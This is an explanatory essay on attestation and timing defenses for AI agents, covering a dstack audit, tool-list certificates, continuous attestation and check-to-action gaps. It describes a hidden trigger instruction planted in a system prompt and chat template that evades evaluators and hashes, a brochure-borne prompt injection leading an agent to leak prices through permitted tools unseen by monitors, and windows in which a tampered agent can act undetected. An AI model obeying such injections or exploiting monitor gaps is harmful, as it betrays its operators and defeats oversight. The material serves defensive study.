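zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* (2025) examines a design for Intel TDX that combines a runtime register with a key service. dstack is an open-source system from Phala Network for running containers in confidential virtual machines. The developer describes the application in a single file, which names the containers, includes any startup script and lists the environment variables that the machine will accept.

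As the machine starts, dstack extends RTMR[3] with five events: a start marker, the application ID, the hash of the description file (the compose hash), the machine instance ID and an end marker. It then requests the keys for the disk and for the encrypted environment variables. If the quote contains a non-zero configuration ID, the compose hash must match it or the setup fails. A separate tool computes the expected register values on a computer without TDX. dstack measures the kernel's command line into RTMR[2] rather than the customary RTMR[1], so a verifier has to know the particular system's conventions.

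The list of permitted variables solves the LD_PRELOAD problem because the names are in the measured file, and the machine discards any variable that the file doesn't list. The values arrive later in encrypted form, but the encryption doesn't prove who wrote them. The auditors found that anyone can obtain the application's public key and encrypt a replacement value. If the buyer stored its order limit in such a variable, a malicious host could raise the limit. Phala plans to add authentication, but a builder can avoid the problem by writing the limit into the measured file.

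The auditors also found that the description file could refer to a container by a movable label such as "latest". Whoever controls the container store could then point the label to different software without changing the compose hash. Phala agreed to require developers to name production containers by their hashes. Agents have the same problem wherever a measured text refers to something outside itself. For example, if a prompt tells the agent to follow the policy at a web address, the prompt's hash does not cover that policy.

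Another flaw was that the key service in dstack's default test setup released the original keys whatever the compose hash was. A malicious host could therefore change the startup script, which runs with full privileges, and use it to send out the application's secrets. RTMR[3] recorded the change, but the key service never compared the value with anything. Phala responded by extending its documentation.

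Finally, dstack loaded two configuration files without measuring them. zkSecurity rated this as low severity, and Phala published its reasons for considering it unnecessary to measure them. Measuring them may be unnecessary for many applications, but one of the files holds the application's own settings. A developer might naturally put a system prompt there, and that prompt would not be measured.

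### Tool sets that change after approval

Measuring tool definitions at startup is enough only if the list then stays fixed. For agents that acquire tools while running, Zhou proposes a capability-bound certificate. It extends X.509, the certificate format that websites use, and ties the agent's identity and public key to a named model, limits on delegation and a list of tools. For each tool the list gives an identifier, a version, a hash hᵢ and permissions. The certificate contains one hash of the entire list:

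H_cert = SHA-256(canonical({(idᵢ, versionᵢ, hᵢ, permissionsᵢ)}))

When the agent requests a credential at time t, a verifier hashes the agent's current list in the same way to obtain H(t). It grants access only if H(t) = H_cert, the signatures on the certificate are valid, the agent is within its limits and nobody has revoked the certificate. If the buyer adds a file-sharing tool, H(t) changes and the agent loses access to the ordering system until a responsible person or organization approves a new certificate. New messages and memories do not change the hash.

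The verifier can hash only the tool list it receives, so a dishonest operator could add a tool and still submit the old list. With attestation, the supplier has reason to believe the list is complete if measured code inside the TEE produces it and controls every tool call.

Zhou tested the hash comparison in a group of five agents that made live calls to a language model. The comparison detected both an added tool and a tool whose code had changed under the same name, whereas OAuth, a common standard for granting access, detected neither. In 90 runs without an attack, with 630 tool calls in total, the system raised no false alarms. All its checks and records added about 10 milliseconds to runs of about 60 seconds. Since Zhou designed both the attacks and the defense, these results show that the comparison works, but not how often real tools change after approval.

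Closed-source tools remain the weak point, because hᵢ covers only their name, version and format of requests and answers, not their source code. The operator of a translation service could start saving a copy of every document without changing anything hᵢ covers. Zhou suggests catching such changes by rerunning the agent on recorded inputs and comparing the outputs, but a service that secretly keeps copies can return the same translations as before. The supplier would have to trust the service's operator, demand attestation from the service too, or insist that the agent never send prices to the service.

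Frequent tool updates also add work. Zhou estimates that an agent with ten tools that change weekly would need about 520 certificate operations a year, and suggests that certificates could accept a range of versions, such as any 2.x version of a search tool. This would reduce the work but allow code that nobody has reviewed. The basic scheme also reveals the full tool list to every verifier. A variant that proves facts about the list without revealing it takes 13.8 milliseconds to verify instead of 97 microseconds.

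### Can test questions reveal a swapped component?

A counterpart might prefer to judge the agent's answers to test questions instead of checking hashes. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*. They divided an agent into six parts: the model, the system prompt, the tool definitions, the retrieval system, the software libraries and a program that edits the final output. They built six tampered versions, each with one part altered in a way designed to leave most answers correct. The clean version and the six tampered ones each answered 120 synthetic tasks in nine runs, which gave 7,560 scored answers. The tasks included answering factual questions, making policy decisions, choosing tools and protecting secrets.

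| Evaluator | Clean version accepted | Tampered versions accepted (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rules | 97.6% | 88.6% |
| Strict rules | 85.4% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-8B as judge | 99.9% | 89.3% |
| GPT-5-nano as judge | 99.7% | 94.1% |
| Comparison of component hashes | 100% | 0% |

Su and colleagues conclude that stronger evaluators are worse at detecting tampering. The figures support a slightly weaker conclusion, since the two language models, Qwen3-8B and GPT-5-nano, also accepted more clean answers than the standard rules did. The gap in acceptance rates between clean and tampered versions was 9.0 percentage points with the rules, 10.6 with Qwen3-8B and 5.6 with GPT-5-nano. Still, none of these evaluators could reliably identify a tampered version. When asked to look for signs of tampering, GPT-5-nano flagged 54.0 percent of the clean answers and 52.6 percent of those produced with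 an altered prompt.

Tests detected changes when they covered the behavior that had changed. For example, the version with altered output editing failed every task about protecting secrets. A tester who doesn't know what changed can't be sure that the questions cover it.

The paper also derives a limit on any such test. Let ε be the average difference between the clean and tampered versions' outputs on the test questions, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different. After N questions, the probability of an alarm for the tampered version can exceed the probability of a false alarm by at most Nε. If ε is 0, no number of questions helps. If ε is 0.01, about 74,000 questions are enough under the paper's formula to keep the error rate at 5 percent, provided the tester knows which difference to look for.

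Su and colleagues tested whether a harmful change could go unnoticed by hiding an instruction in the system prompt that took effect only when a trigger appeared in the user's message. With Qwen2.5-7B, every decision on ordinary tasks matched the one made with the clean prompt. Of the model's answers to 58 questions containing the trigger, 81 percent were harmful. Comparing the prompt's hash with the expected one revealed the change without asking the model any questions.

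The hashes scored perfectly because every tampered version changed a part that the researchers had hashed. They therefore also changed parts they had not hashed. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 altered a third of the outputs, but all the hashes still matched. The researchers then moved the hidden instruction to the chat template, the fixed pattern in which the software wraps messages before the model reads them. This version passed both the ordinary tests and the hash comparison, yet 86 percent of its answers to triggered questions were harmful. Hashing the complete prompt, with the template applied, would have caught it.

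Another limit of the experiment is that the tampered agents used models with at most 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. The hashes also came from ordinary software records, which a dishonest operator could forge. A TEE addresses the forgery problem if measured code computes the hashes. The supplier therefore needs component hashes to detect a swap, and can use tests to learn how an approved configuration behaves.

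The hashes cannot replace those tests. When Su and colleagues reworded a system prompt without changing its meaning, the hash comparison failed although every decision stayed the same. A mismatch is therefore a reason to read the new prompt, but it does not prove harm. A match does not predict behavior either. The researchers repeated the trigger experiment with other models, and the share of harmful answers ranged from 48 percent with Llama-3.1-8B to 100 percent with Qwen2.5-14B. Even if the supplier is certain that the buyer's prompt forbids passing on prices, it may still not know how often the model will obey the prompt.

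## Keeping the evidence valid between attestation and action

Suppose that the buyer's machine now measures its prompt, settings and tool definitions, and that at nine o'clock the supplier receives a quote in which every value is correct. The supplier's agent sends the price list at ten past nine, and the buyer's agent places an order at half past. The supplier needs the quote to describe the machine that handles the list and the order at those later times. This can fail in three ways:

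| Failure | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | The buyer presents a genuine quote from last month, before someone changed the prompt | A nonce in the report data |
| Relay | An unapproved machine answers the supplier and presents the approved machine's quote | A hash of the connection's key in the report data |
| Later change | The approved machine produces the quote, and an intruder then alters it | Repeated measurement, or a record of the last change |

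A system needs all three remedies, because a machine that an intruder took over ten seconds ago can still answer a new nonce over its own connection.

### Old quotes

A nonce shows that the signature is recent, but not that the measurements are. A TDX machine that started three weeks ago returns a three-week-old launch measurement under a signature made one second ago. The runtime registers are more recent only if a program has extended them since then.

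Builders can easily overlook the nonce, as Trail of Bits found in WhatsApp's system. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the research nonprofit MITRE, also allows a short-lived timestamp from a trusted clock or a hardware counter that only goes up.

Even with a nonce, shortcuts in TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, can allow old evidence to be reused. A returning client may send "early data" before finishing the handshake that sets up the connection. An attacker can record this data and resend it, and if several machines share the keys for resuming sessions, a different machine may accept it. Spina and colleagues therefore require attested servers to disable or reject early data.

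A client can also resume an earlier session without attesting the server again. The resumed session has new encryption keys, but its evidence dates from the original handshake. The framework suggests disabling resumption, limiting it to the interval between two attestations, or having the client ask for the machine's current status before sending anything.

### Genuine quotes over the wrong connection

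In a relay attack, an attacker forwards the supplier's nonce to an approved machine and passes back that machine's fresh, genuine quote. The key binding described in the first section exposes this, because the key on the attacker's connection does not match the hash in the report data.

This works only while the private key stays in the TEE. Code that takes over the agent's operating system may be able to copy a key held in ordinary memory, and anyone with the copy can pose as the approved machine. Spina and colleagues require operators to disclose where they keep the key, because it is better protected in storage the operating system cannot reach.

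The encrypted connection must also end inside the TEE. Many companies put a load balancer in front of their servers, and some load balancers decrypt each connection and open a new one to the server. The supplier then sees the load balancer's key, which does not match the quote. According to Spina and colleagues, such intermediaries affect most real deployments. The simplest solution is a load balancer that forwards traffic without decrypting it. Otherwise, the two agents can set up a second encrypted channel inside the first and bind that channel's key to the quote. An operator can also attest the load balancer, but the supplier must then trust it to behave correctly.

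Designers disagree about when to send the evidence. IETF's *Pre-, Intra- and Post-handshake Attestation* (2026) sorts the proposals by whether attestation happens before, during or after the TLS handshake. Spina and colleagues report that formal analysis by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, found relay attacks on some designs that attest during the handshake. The analysis also found that attestation after the handshake is secure against relay attacks if no intermediary decrypts the connection.

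There is no finished standard for this. In September 2026, the page for the responsible IETF working group, *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, listed one adopted document, on security goals and use cases, and listed the protocol proposals only as related drafts. A builder who chooses one of these proposals should record which, so that a counterpart can look up the known attacks on it.

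### Changes that disappear before the next check

Even with a fresh quote over the right connection, the supplier knows little about the machine's state a minute earlier. An intruder could replace a program, use it and restore the original before the next check. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem for microcontrollers, the small computers in sensors and appliances. In one of its examples, an electricity meter reports false readings all day and reinstalls its approved program just before the daily attestation.

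The paper defines security through a game between a verifier and an attacker. M is the program the verifier expects, and AR(t) is the content of the device's program memory at time t.

1. The verifier chooses a time t₀.
2. The attacker takes control of all the software on the device and may request attestations at will.
3. At a later time t_att, the verifier sends a new challenge.
4. The attacker wins if the verifier accepts the response although AR(t) ≠ M at some time t between t₀ and t_att.

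A scheme is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power has more than a negligible chance of winning. An attacker can beat ordinary attestation by restoring M before t_att.

More frequent measurement narrows the gap but is expensive. Suppose that the fastest malware needs a million processor cycles to install itself, act and disappear. To be certain of catching it, the device may run its normal application for fewer than a million cycles between measurements. Measuring 4 kilobytes of program memory takes about 3.6 million cycles, roughly half a second on such a device. The share of time left for the application is therefore

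U < 1,000,000 / (1,000,000 + 3,600,000) ≈ 21.7%

The device would spend almost four fifths of its time measuring itself, and faster malware would make the figure worse.

RATA instead records when the program last changed. A small hardware circuit monitors program memory and, at every write, stores the current time in a field that software can read but not write. The field lies inside the attested memory, so the attestation result also authenticates the stored time. The verifier accepts only if the memory matches M and the last change came before t₀. If t₀ is two hours ago and the last change was 40 minutes ago, the verifier rejects the device even though the present program is correct.

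Many microcontrollers have no reliable clock, so a second version of RATA stores a challenge instead of a time. After the program changes, the circuit saves the challenge from the next attestation request. If a later response still contains that challenge, the verifier knows that the program has not changed since the attestation in which it sent the challenge. The device must check that each request comes from the verifier, because malware could otherwise change the program and hide the change by submitting an old challenge itself.

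De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues prove both versions secure under their definition, assuming the underlying attestation scheme is secure, and they verify the circuit's logic with an automated checker. The clock version adds 1.4 percent to the processor's logic and registers. The version without a clock adds 3.8 percent to the logic and 4.8 percent to the registers. Attestation also becomes about ten times faster for a 4-kilobyte program, because a verifier who already knows the program needs only the 32-byte record of its last change.

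This guarantee does not cover an agent's prompts, because they are data and the definition covers only program memory. That limit is reasonable for devices that cannot execute anything stored in data memory. Suppose a document containing a malicious instruction enters the buyer's prompt between t₀ and t_att, and the agent sends the price list to a competitor. The harness's code and the stored time do not change, so the verifier accepts, which is correct under the paper's definition.

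Extending the record to all of the agent's data would not solve this. The harness writes new text into memory at every turn, so the record would always show a recent change. RATA is useful because program memory should hardly ever change. The same could be true of the system prompt and tool definitions if the builder kept them in a separate region that nothing may write to after startup, but not of retrieved documents and messages. RATA also needs a modified processor, and the prototype is a microcontroller with 64 kilobytes of address space, so the buyer cannot simply enable it on a cloud machine.

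### A stolen key that keeps passing

An intruder who makes a later change can also defeat attestation by taking the key that signs the evidence. Hristozov, Wettermann and Huber (2022) demonstrated this on a Bluetooth microcontroller in *A TOCTOU Attack on DICE Attestation*. Each time a device using the DICE industry standard starts, it computes its attestation key from a built-in secret and the hashes of its software. If the software has been altered, the key is different and the verifier rejects the device.

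The scheme is vulnerable because the application can read the key while running. The researchers planted a memory bug in the approved software and exploited it over the network. Their malware copied the valid key to permanent storage and changed the software so that, after every restart, the old key replaced the newly computed one. The device kept passing attestation with altered software. It signed each new nonce from the verifier correctly because the saved key no longer depended on what the device was running.

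Hristozov and colleagues favor two remedies. In the first, the device can mix a value unique to each start, such as a nonce from the verifier, into the key computation, so a saved key fails as soon as the verifier requires a restart with a new value. In the second, the device can attest immediately after starting and delete the key before it opens any network service. Both remedies require a restart for each new attestation, which is dangerous in a machine such as a car's control unit and inconvenient for an agent halfway through a negotiation.

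The attack does not apply directly to TDX, where the signing key is in a separate enclave that the agent's software cannot read. But the agent's virtual machine holds other secrets that it obtained by passing attestation once, such as the private key for its connections and the credentials for the ordering system. An intruder who copies them can use them after the machine has changed, so these secrets should expire quickly.

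### MITRE's draft for continuous attestation

The framework by Spina and colleagues is meant to make these checks continuous in TEEs. A working group of MITRE and two companies, Fr0ntierX and Invary, released version 0.9.6 for public review in May 2026. MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation*, which announces the draft, says that continuous attestation at runtime "remains largely undefined". The draft sets requirements but reports no experiments, so it provides no evidence of how many attacks its checks would catch.

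It divides the evidence into three layers:

| Layer | What it should establish | Main evidence | When the machine collects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | The TEE is genuine and its firmware is acceptable | Hardware report, boot measurements, firmware versions | Mainly at startup |
| Image | The loaded software is the intended software | Hashes and signatures of containers, log of loaded programs | At startup and when containers start or change |
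| Runtime | The system is still intact and behaves as expected | Kernel structures, new processes, network connections | Every 60 seconds by default |

An appraiser, a program inside the TEE or next to it, compares the evidence with reference values. The platform and image layers can only pass or fail. The runtime layer can also raise an alert, which reports unusual behavior without withdrawing trust. A failure in any active layer makes the whole machine fail appraisal, and the organization relying on it should then withdraw the machine's keys and access.

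Only the signed verdict leaves the machine, which keeps the raw evidence private but limits what a counterpart learns. The supplier resembles the framework's "end user", who sees the hardware evidence for the connection and perhaps a summary of the current status, but not the container hashes or runtime logs. The buyer, as the application's operator, decides which runtime behavior counts as normal. It cannot override the platform vendor's reference values for the kernel and the monitoring software, but it could approve a connection that the supplier would object to. Spina and colleagues recommend including a hash of the appraiser's policy in the evidence. The supplier should ask for that policy and check it against the hash.

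The framework places its AI controls within the image and runtime layers:

- *Model weights.* Files can exceed 100 gigabytes, so the machine does not hash them at startup as it would a program. It stores them with authenticated encryption, which makes decryption fail if anyone has altered the file. Someone who holds the key could still encrypt a different model, so a counterpart also needs the digest that the framework tells operators to record, or the publisher's signature.
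- *System prompts, filter rules and safety policies.* The machine measures these files as it loads them, much as the loader in the previous section does.
- *Retrieval.* A signed list names the approved document collections and databases, and the runtime layer reports or blocks connections to any others. The control covers where a passage comes from. A malicious sentence in an approved database passes.
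- *Changes in the model's behavior.* The framework provides a place to plug in outside monitoring tools, but leaves the format of their evidence to a later version.

It also leaves attestation between agents, including repeated attestation during a session, to future work.

Verdicts need protection from replay just as quotes do, since an intruder could resend an old "pass". Each verdict carries a counter, and the receiver rejects any verdict whose counter is not higher than the last one it received. A restart resets the counter to zero, and the receiver must then drop all earlier trust and require a complete new attestation.

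### How much an agent can do before the cut-off

The framework recommends a cut-off at twice the reporting interval. If a machine sends no evidence for that long, the system declares it failed. With the default interval, the cut-off comes after 120 seconds. The number of actions an agent can take in that time is

N = r × W

where r is the number of actions per second and W is the length of the window. At an assumed two actions a second, 120 seconds of silence allows 240 actions. If each were an order just under the 10,000-euro limit, they would add up to almost 2.4 million euros.

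If an intruder makes a lasting change that the monitor can detect, the next check finds it within about 60 seconds, or 120 actions. If the intruder reverses the change before that check, the monitor may never find it, so the time to detection has no upper limit.

Credentials can extend the window. Spina and colleagues advise that they last no longer than two to three intervals, which is at most 180 seconds here. If a silent machine renews a 180-second credential just before the cut-off and the operator lets it expire instead of revoking it, the agent can use it until 300 seconds after the silence began, long enough for 600 actions. Shortening the interval to five seconds would cut the 240 actions to 20, but the machine would have to run twelve times as many checks.

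Even a short window is too long for the price list, because a single message can leak it. It would be better to attest again immediately before each high-stakes action. The framework supports this through on-demand attestation, in which an authorized party requests new evidence without waiting for the timer. The supplier would request evidence before it sends the list and again before it accepts an order. Routine actions, such as searching the buyer's own documents, could rely on the periodic checks.

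The quote itself takes about a tenth of a second in Jin and colleagues' system. Two such checks a second would take up about a fifth of the agent's time, but the delay would be negligible for an agent that places ten orders a day. A full runtime check may take much longer, since according to Spina and colleagues it can involve examining gigabytes of kernel memory. Skipping that part to save time and requesting only a new quote would defeat the purpose, because the quote would put a new signature on the old launch measurement.

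A fraction of a second still passes between the new evidence and the action. The evidence also does not cover changes in outside systems between two of the agent's tool calls. Once the supplier has sent the price list, a later attestation cannot retrieve it.

### What runtime evidence records

The most established form of runtime evidence is the load-time integrity log. On Linux, the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) keeps this log. Each time the kernel loads a program, shared library or kernel module, IMA hashes the file and adds an entry. The appraiser compares the entries with a list of approved hashes. If an intruder starts a new program an hour after startup, the program's hash appears in the log, although the launch measurement stays the same.

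IMA records what the machine loads but doesn't track what a program does once it is running. It is also less dependable for interpreted languages such as Python, which many harnesses use. Spina and colleagues warn that IMA may miss scripts that a program fetches or generates while running. The log would then contain the approved Python interpreter but perhaps not the new script. A builder can reduce this problem by shipping all scripts in the measured image and blocking the harness from running any others.

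Other checks examine the running system. The monitor hashes the system call table, because rootkits often redirect its entries, and checks the loaded kernel modules against a list. These checks miss an intruder who attaches code to kernel functions through Linux's debugging features, unless the monitor also lists those attachments. For applications, the monitor records each new process and outgoing connection and compares them with what the operator allows. It can also count each program's system calls and flag unusual patterns.

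Control-flow attestation goes further by checking the path a program takes through its branches as it runs. In C-FLAT, a system that De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues describe, the developer adds instructions that record this path, and the verifier checks whether the program's design permits it. This catches attacks that leave every file unchanged but make the program run pieces of its own code in an unintended order. The verifier still needs ordinary attestation to confirm that nobody has removed the recording instructions.

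### An injected instruction that looks normal

All of this evidence can look normal while an agent obeys an attacker. Suppose a competitor of the supplier sends the buyer a brochure, which the buyer adds to its approved document collection. One sentence in the brochure tells purchasing agents to include other suppliers' current prices in their next message to the competitor. During a negotiation with the competitor, the harness retrieves the passage and puts it in the prompt. The model follows the instruction and requests the message tool, and the harness sends the message with the prices.

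| Evidence | What the monitor records |
|---|---|
| Load-time log | No new entry, because no new program starts |
| Kernel structures | No change |
| Processes | The same harness, with no new process |
| Connections | The approved document store, model and messaging service |
| Requests to the kernel | The usual pattern for one search and one message |
| Control flow | Search, build the prompt, call the model, read its request, send the message |

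The harness follows the same code path whether it sends the competitor harmful text or a harmless question about delivery dates, and only the text differs. Observing the model is no better for telling the two apart, because it processes both with the same arithmetic.

Some injected instructions do leave traces. If the brochure told the agent to open a command line or upload the price list to an unknown address, the monitor would record an unexpected process or a forbidden connection. Runtime evidence therefore makes it harder to turn an injection into a wider break-in. But an attacker who uses only the agent's permitted tools avoids these alarms and can still leak the prices.

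Spina and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They place adversarial prompt injection at the application or data layer, outside the scope of infrastructure attestation. They also exclude attacks that alter data without altering the path through the code, such as changing the flag that marks a user as an administrator. The framework elsewhere lists prompt injection as a reason to monitor a model's behavior, but its only control for this is the connection for outside tools that detect statistical drift. These tools compare many outputs over time, so they would probably not detect one message with a few extra prices.

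*Dynamic Attestation for AI Agent Communication* (Jiang and Wang, 2025; IETF draft, expiry date May 17, 2026) would widen the evidence to cover an agent's models, tools, policies and context. It argues that these can change often and unpredictably in long sessions, so the agent's counterpart needs updated evidence about them. A verifier can compare each new hash of a model, tool or policy with an approved value, but it has no approved value for the context of a conversation that has not yet taken place. A hash of the context can help someone establish later what the agent had read, but the supplier cannot use it to determine beforehand whether the next document is safe.

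## Closing the gap between an agent's own check and its next action

Repeated attestation can give the supplier good evidence that nobody altered the buyer's machine before it placed an order, but the agent may still act on outdated information. After the agent reads a price, a file or a web page, the model reasons for several seconds, and the original may change before the harness acts.

Say that the buyer wants 1,000 connectors from the supplier:

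| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The harness reads a price of 9.40 euros each |
| 0–10 s | The model compares offers and decides to order |
| 6 s | The supplier raises the price to 10.60 euros |
| 10 s | The harness computes 9,400 euros, finds it below the limit, and orders 1,000 connectors |
| 10.1 s | The supplier's server accepts the order at the current price, 10,600 euros in total |

Measured code can enforce a spending limit only if the amount it checks is the amount the buyer will owe. Suppose an agent's harness checks an order by multiplying the quantity by a ten-second-old price, then sends only the item and the quantity. If the price has risen since, the order could be 600 euros over the limit even though the measured code ran as written and every register still holds the approved value.

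*Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) measured an average delay of 6.51 seconds between observation and action for agents that operate desktop programs, with a range of 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. According to *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026), most agents that use graphical interfaces don't revise an unfinished decision when the screen changes.

If changes arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per second, the probability of at least one change during a gap of g seconds is

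P = 1 − e^(−λg)

If a price changes once a minute on average, the probability that it changes during a ten-second gap between the check and the action is about 15 percent. Shortening the gap to a tenth of a second reduces the probability to 0.17 percent. For a price that changes once an hour on average, the probability with a ten-second gap is 0.28 percent. The formula does not apply if someone deliberately times the change.

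### TOCTOU-Bench

In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined how often agents' plans contain such a gap. They started with 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a test environment in which agents use simulated banking, workplace chat, travel and office tools. They removed tasks about prompt injection and tasks with fewer than two tool calls, which left 66. They labeled a task vulnerable if, in its reference sequence of tool calls, one call read something and a later call depended on it being unchanged. Fifty-six of the 66 tasks met this criterion. The label marks a possible problem, and many of these changes would do less harm than a wrong price.

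They tested three countermeasures, with GPT-4o as the main model.

Prompt rewriting uses a language model to reword the user's request so that it asks for one conditional action instead of a check followed by an action. The agent produced vulnerable plans for 55 of the 66 tasks before rewriting and 53 after, and no safe plan became vulnerable. Lilienthal and Hong suggest that the original requests were too explicit to leave much room for different plans. Rewording also can't supply a conditional tool if the agent has only separate tools for reading and writing.

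In state monitoring, GPT-4o reads the tool descriptions and marks every ordered pair of tools that could form a risky check and use. As the agent runs, a monitor stops any call that would complete a marked pair. It detected 25 percent of the vulnerable reference sequences, or about 14 of 56, but only 14 percent of the vulnerable sequences that the agent planned. The monitor used only the tool descriptions, whereas the human labelers also considered the request and the plan.

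The software replaces the second call of a marked pair with a fused tool that performs both calls. In the Slack environment, the only one in which the researchers tested fused tools separately, the average time between the two calls fell from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds. In the paper's example logs, however, the model had already written its message when the software made the replacement. The fused tool fetches the channel list again and sends the message, but the logs show no comparison between the new list and the old one. Without a comparison, a fused tool for the buyer would read the new price of 10.60 euros and place the order anyway.

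With all three measures in place, the share of executed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12 to 8 percent across the 66 tasks, and the average gap fell from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds. The paper gives only percentages, which correspond to about eight runs and five. The 12 percent is hard to reconcile with vulnerable plans for 55 of the 66 tasks unless it counts only the gaps that the monitor detected. A detection rate of 14 percent would fit, since 14 percent of 55 is about eight. If so, the 12 and 8 percent figures both omit most of the vulnerable runs.

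### Browser agents and a changing ticket price

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, studied the gap within a single step on a web page. They tested ten open-source agents on nine pages they had built, called DynWeb, and on five real sites, including eBay, Amazon and Yahoo Finance. The assumed attacker controls a website but has no access to the agent, its model or its prompt. The pages changed in three ways:

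- *Layout.* A subscription window appears over the link that the agent is about to click.
- *Data.* A plane ticket rises from $500 to $700 after the agent has looked at it, although the user set a maximum of $600.
- *Expiry.* A one-time password becomes invalid before the agent submits it.

The agents made the intended mistake in 125 of the 140 combinations of agent and case. The exceptions were three agents that avoided all five layout cases because they select page elements by name instead of clicking at screen coordinates. Every agent failed every data and expiry case. Some of the real-site failures are mild. On Yahoo Finance, for example, an agent failed if it reported a share price that had changed while it was reasoning, which it could hardly avoid because a single reasoning step typically took 5 to 15 seconds.

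The proposed defense, pre-execution validation, uses two functions built into browsers. While the model reasons, these functions record added or removed elements, changes to text and important attributes, and changes in the size of visible elements. Just before the agent acts, the software checks the records, and if it finds any change, it cancels the action and alerts the user.

Jiang and colleagues added this defense to a sample agent from OpenAI and ran each of the 14 cases ten times, counting a case as a failure if the mistake occurred even once. The share of failed cases fell from 100 percent to zero, while a warning in the system prompt to watch for page changes made no measurable difference. The defense added less than 0.05 seconds per step. The results don't show how many tasks the agent finished, and on a page with a live price ticker the defense could cancel one action after another.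 It also checks only the page, so it would miss a new price in the seller's database that the page does not yet show.

About 0.13 seconds remained between the last check and the click. The paper models the reasoning time as uniformly distributed between a and b seconds. An attacker who schedules one page change has a probability of at most w / (b − a) of hitting a window of w seconds. With reasoning times of 10 to 15 seconds, this limit is 0.13 / 5, or 2.6 percent. In a stress test, the attack succeeded in 2 of 1,000 trials when the change came at a fixed time and in 3 of 1,000 when it came at a random time. An attacker whose site receives thousands of agents would still succeed occasionally.

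### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | What happens with the order | Needs the supplier's cooperation? | Gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recheck | The harness reads the price again just before it orders | No | The time between two requests |
| Combined tool | One tool reads the price, compares it with a maximum and orders | Not if it runs in the harness | The time between two requests |
| Conditional action | The order states the expected price or version, and the server refuses a mismatch | Yes | None for the facts in the condition |
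| Lock or price hold | The supplier keeps the price fixed until the buyer decides | Yes | None while the hold lasts |

The harness must perform the recheck, because if the model requests the new price and then reasons about it, a new gap of several seconds opens. A tool that combines the check and the order prevents this, since the model does nothing between the two steps. If that tool runs on the supplier's server as one indivisible operation, it is effectively a conditional order.

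Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared remedies of these kinds on a PostgreSQL database, using 16 operations such as restarting a job or granting a role. In one test, they forced a change into the gap each time. Rechecking and then writing separately produced unsafe results in 45.5 percent of 3,520 decisions, exactly as many as writing without a check. In another test, changes arrived at random. Writing without a check was unsafe in up to 66 percent of attempts under one of the heaviest loads, while rechecking first was unsafe in at most 0.2 percent under any load.

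A recheck therefore works well against changes that happen by chance but poorly against an opponent who can time them. The supplier, or anyone who controls its server, is in a good position to do so because the server receives the recheck as a request. It could return a price of 9.40 euros, then raise the price before the order arrives. Jiang and colleagues' defense works inside the browser and sends the site no signal, so the attackers they tested lacked this advantage.

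The web has long supported conditional actions. A server can label each version of a resource with a tag, and a client can return that tag in the If-Match header. If the tag no longer matches the current version, the server refuses the request with status code 412. Fielding and Reschke (2014) explain in *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP/1.1)* that such conditions prevent one client from accidentally overwriting another's change.

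With a version condition, if the supplier corrects a spelling mistake in the product description, the version changes and the server refuses the order, even though the price is the same. In the forced-change test by Zheng and colleagues, version conditions blocked 80 percent of 1,600 harmless changes, while conditions that named the relevant facts blocked none. Neither kind of condition allowed an unsafe write in the cases it was meant to cover. The share of operations completed safely was 38.1 percent with version conditions and 74.4 percent with conditions that named the relevant facts.

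An explicit condition covers only what its author thought of. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that their explicit conditions did not mention. All five got past those conditions, though version conditions stopped three of them. If the buyer's only condition were on price, an order would go through even if the delivery date had moved from Friday to next year. An order that states a maximum total of 10,000 euros, the latest delivery date and the expected product version would be safer, but it would be refused more often.

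Decisions were also safer when the harness, rather than the model, supplied the version number. When the condition used the number in the model's request, 4.9 percent of decisions were unsafe, because some models wrote a different number from the one they had been shown, and it sometimes matched the new version. None were unsafe when the condition used the number the harness had recorded from its own reading. The models in this comparison were small, and larger ones may copy numbers more reliably, but the harness can record the number without relying on a model.

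The supplier's server can check only the data it holds. If the buyer keeps its spending approvals in another system, someone may withdraw an approval just after the harness checks it. In the equivalent test, 9.1 percent of decisions were unsafe even though the final write was conditional.

Locks avoid refusals by making everyone else wait. A lock that covers only the final check and the write adds little delay: Zheng and colleagues measured a median of 0.52 milliseconds, and 89.8 percent of operations finished safely. A lock that also covers the model's reasoning slows work much more. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several agents running at once on ten workloads with conflicting changes. When each agent held its locks until it finished, agents deadlocked, waiting for each other, an average of 0.81 times per trial, and the group worked only 1.04 times as fast as when agents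 took turns. Letting agents work freely and restarting any that ran into a conflict was slower than taking turns and used 1.83 times as many tokens.

For a purchase, the supplier can instead make a firm offer, such as 9.40 euros for this buyer for the next two minutes. Other customers can keep ordering, and if the buyer's agent crashes, the offer expires. The AP2 payment protocol for agents supports something similar. PayPal describes a version in which the merchant signs the shopping cart to guarantee it will fulfill the order. In AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a Checkout Mandate secures what the agent is buying.

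### Refusals and lost answers

An agent whose action is refused may try again. Zheng and colleagues replayed 1,839 refusals in which no retry was safe. When the models were given only a notice that the version had changed and a possibly outdated copy of the data, they retried in 48.2 percent of cases. When they were given the failed condition and the current value, they retried in 1.6 percent. The buyer's harness should therefore report that the price is now 10.60 euros and the maximum was 9.40, instead of returning a bare error code.

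The usual advice for web clients after a 412 refusal, as in http.dev's *if match*, is to fetch the current version, reapply the change and submit it with the new tag. A harness that did this automatically with an order would buy at the higher price, which the condition was meant to prevent. So the agent has to decide again whether it wants the connectors at that price.

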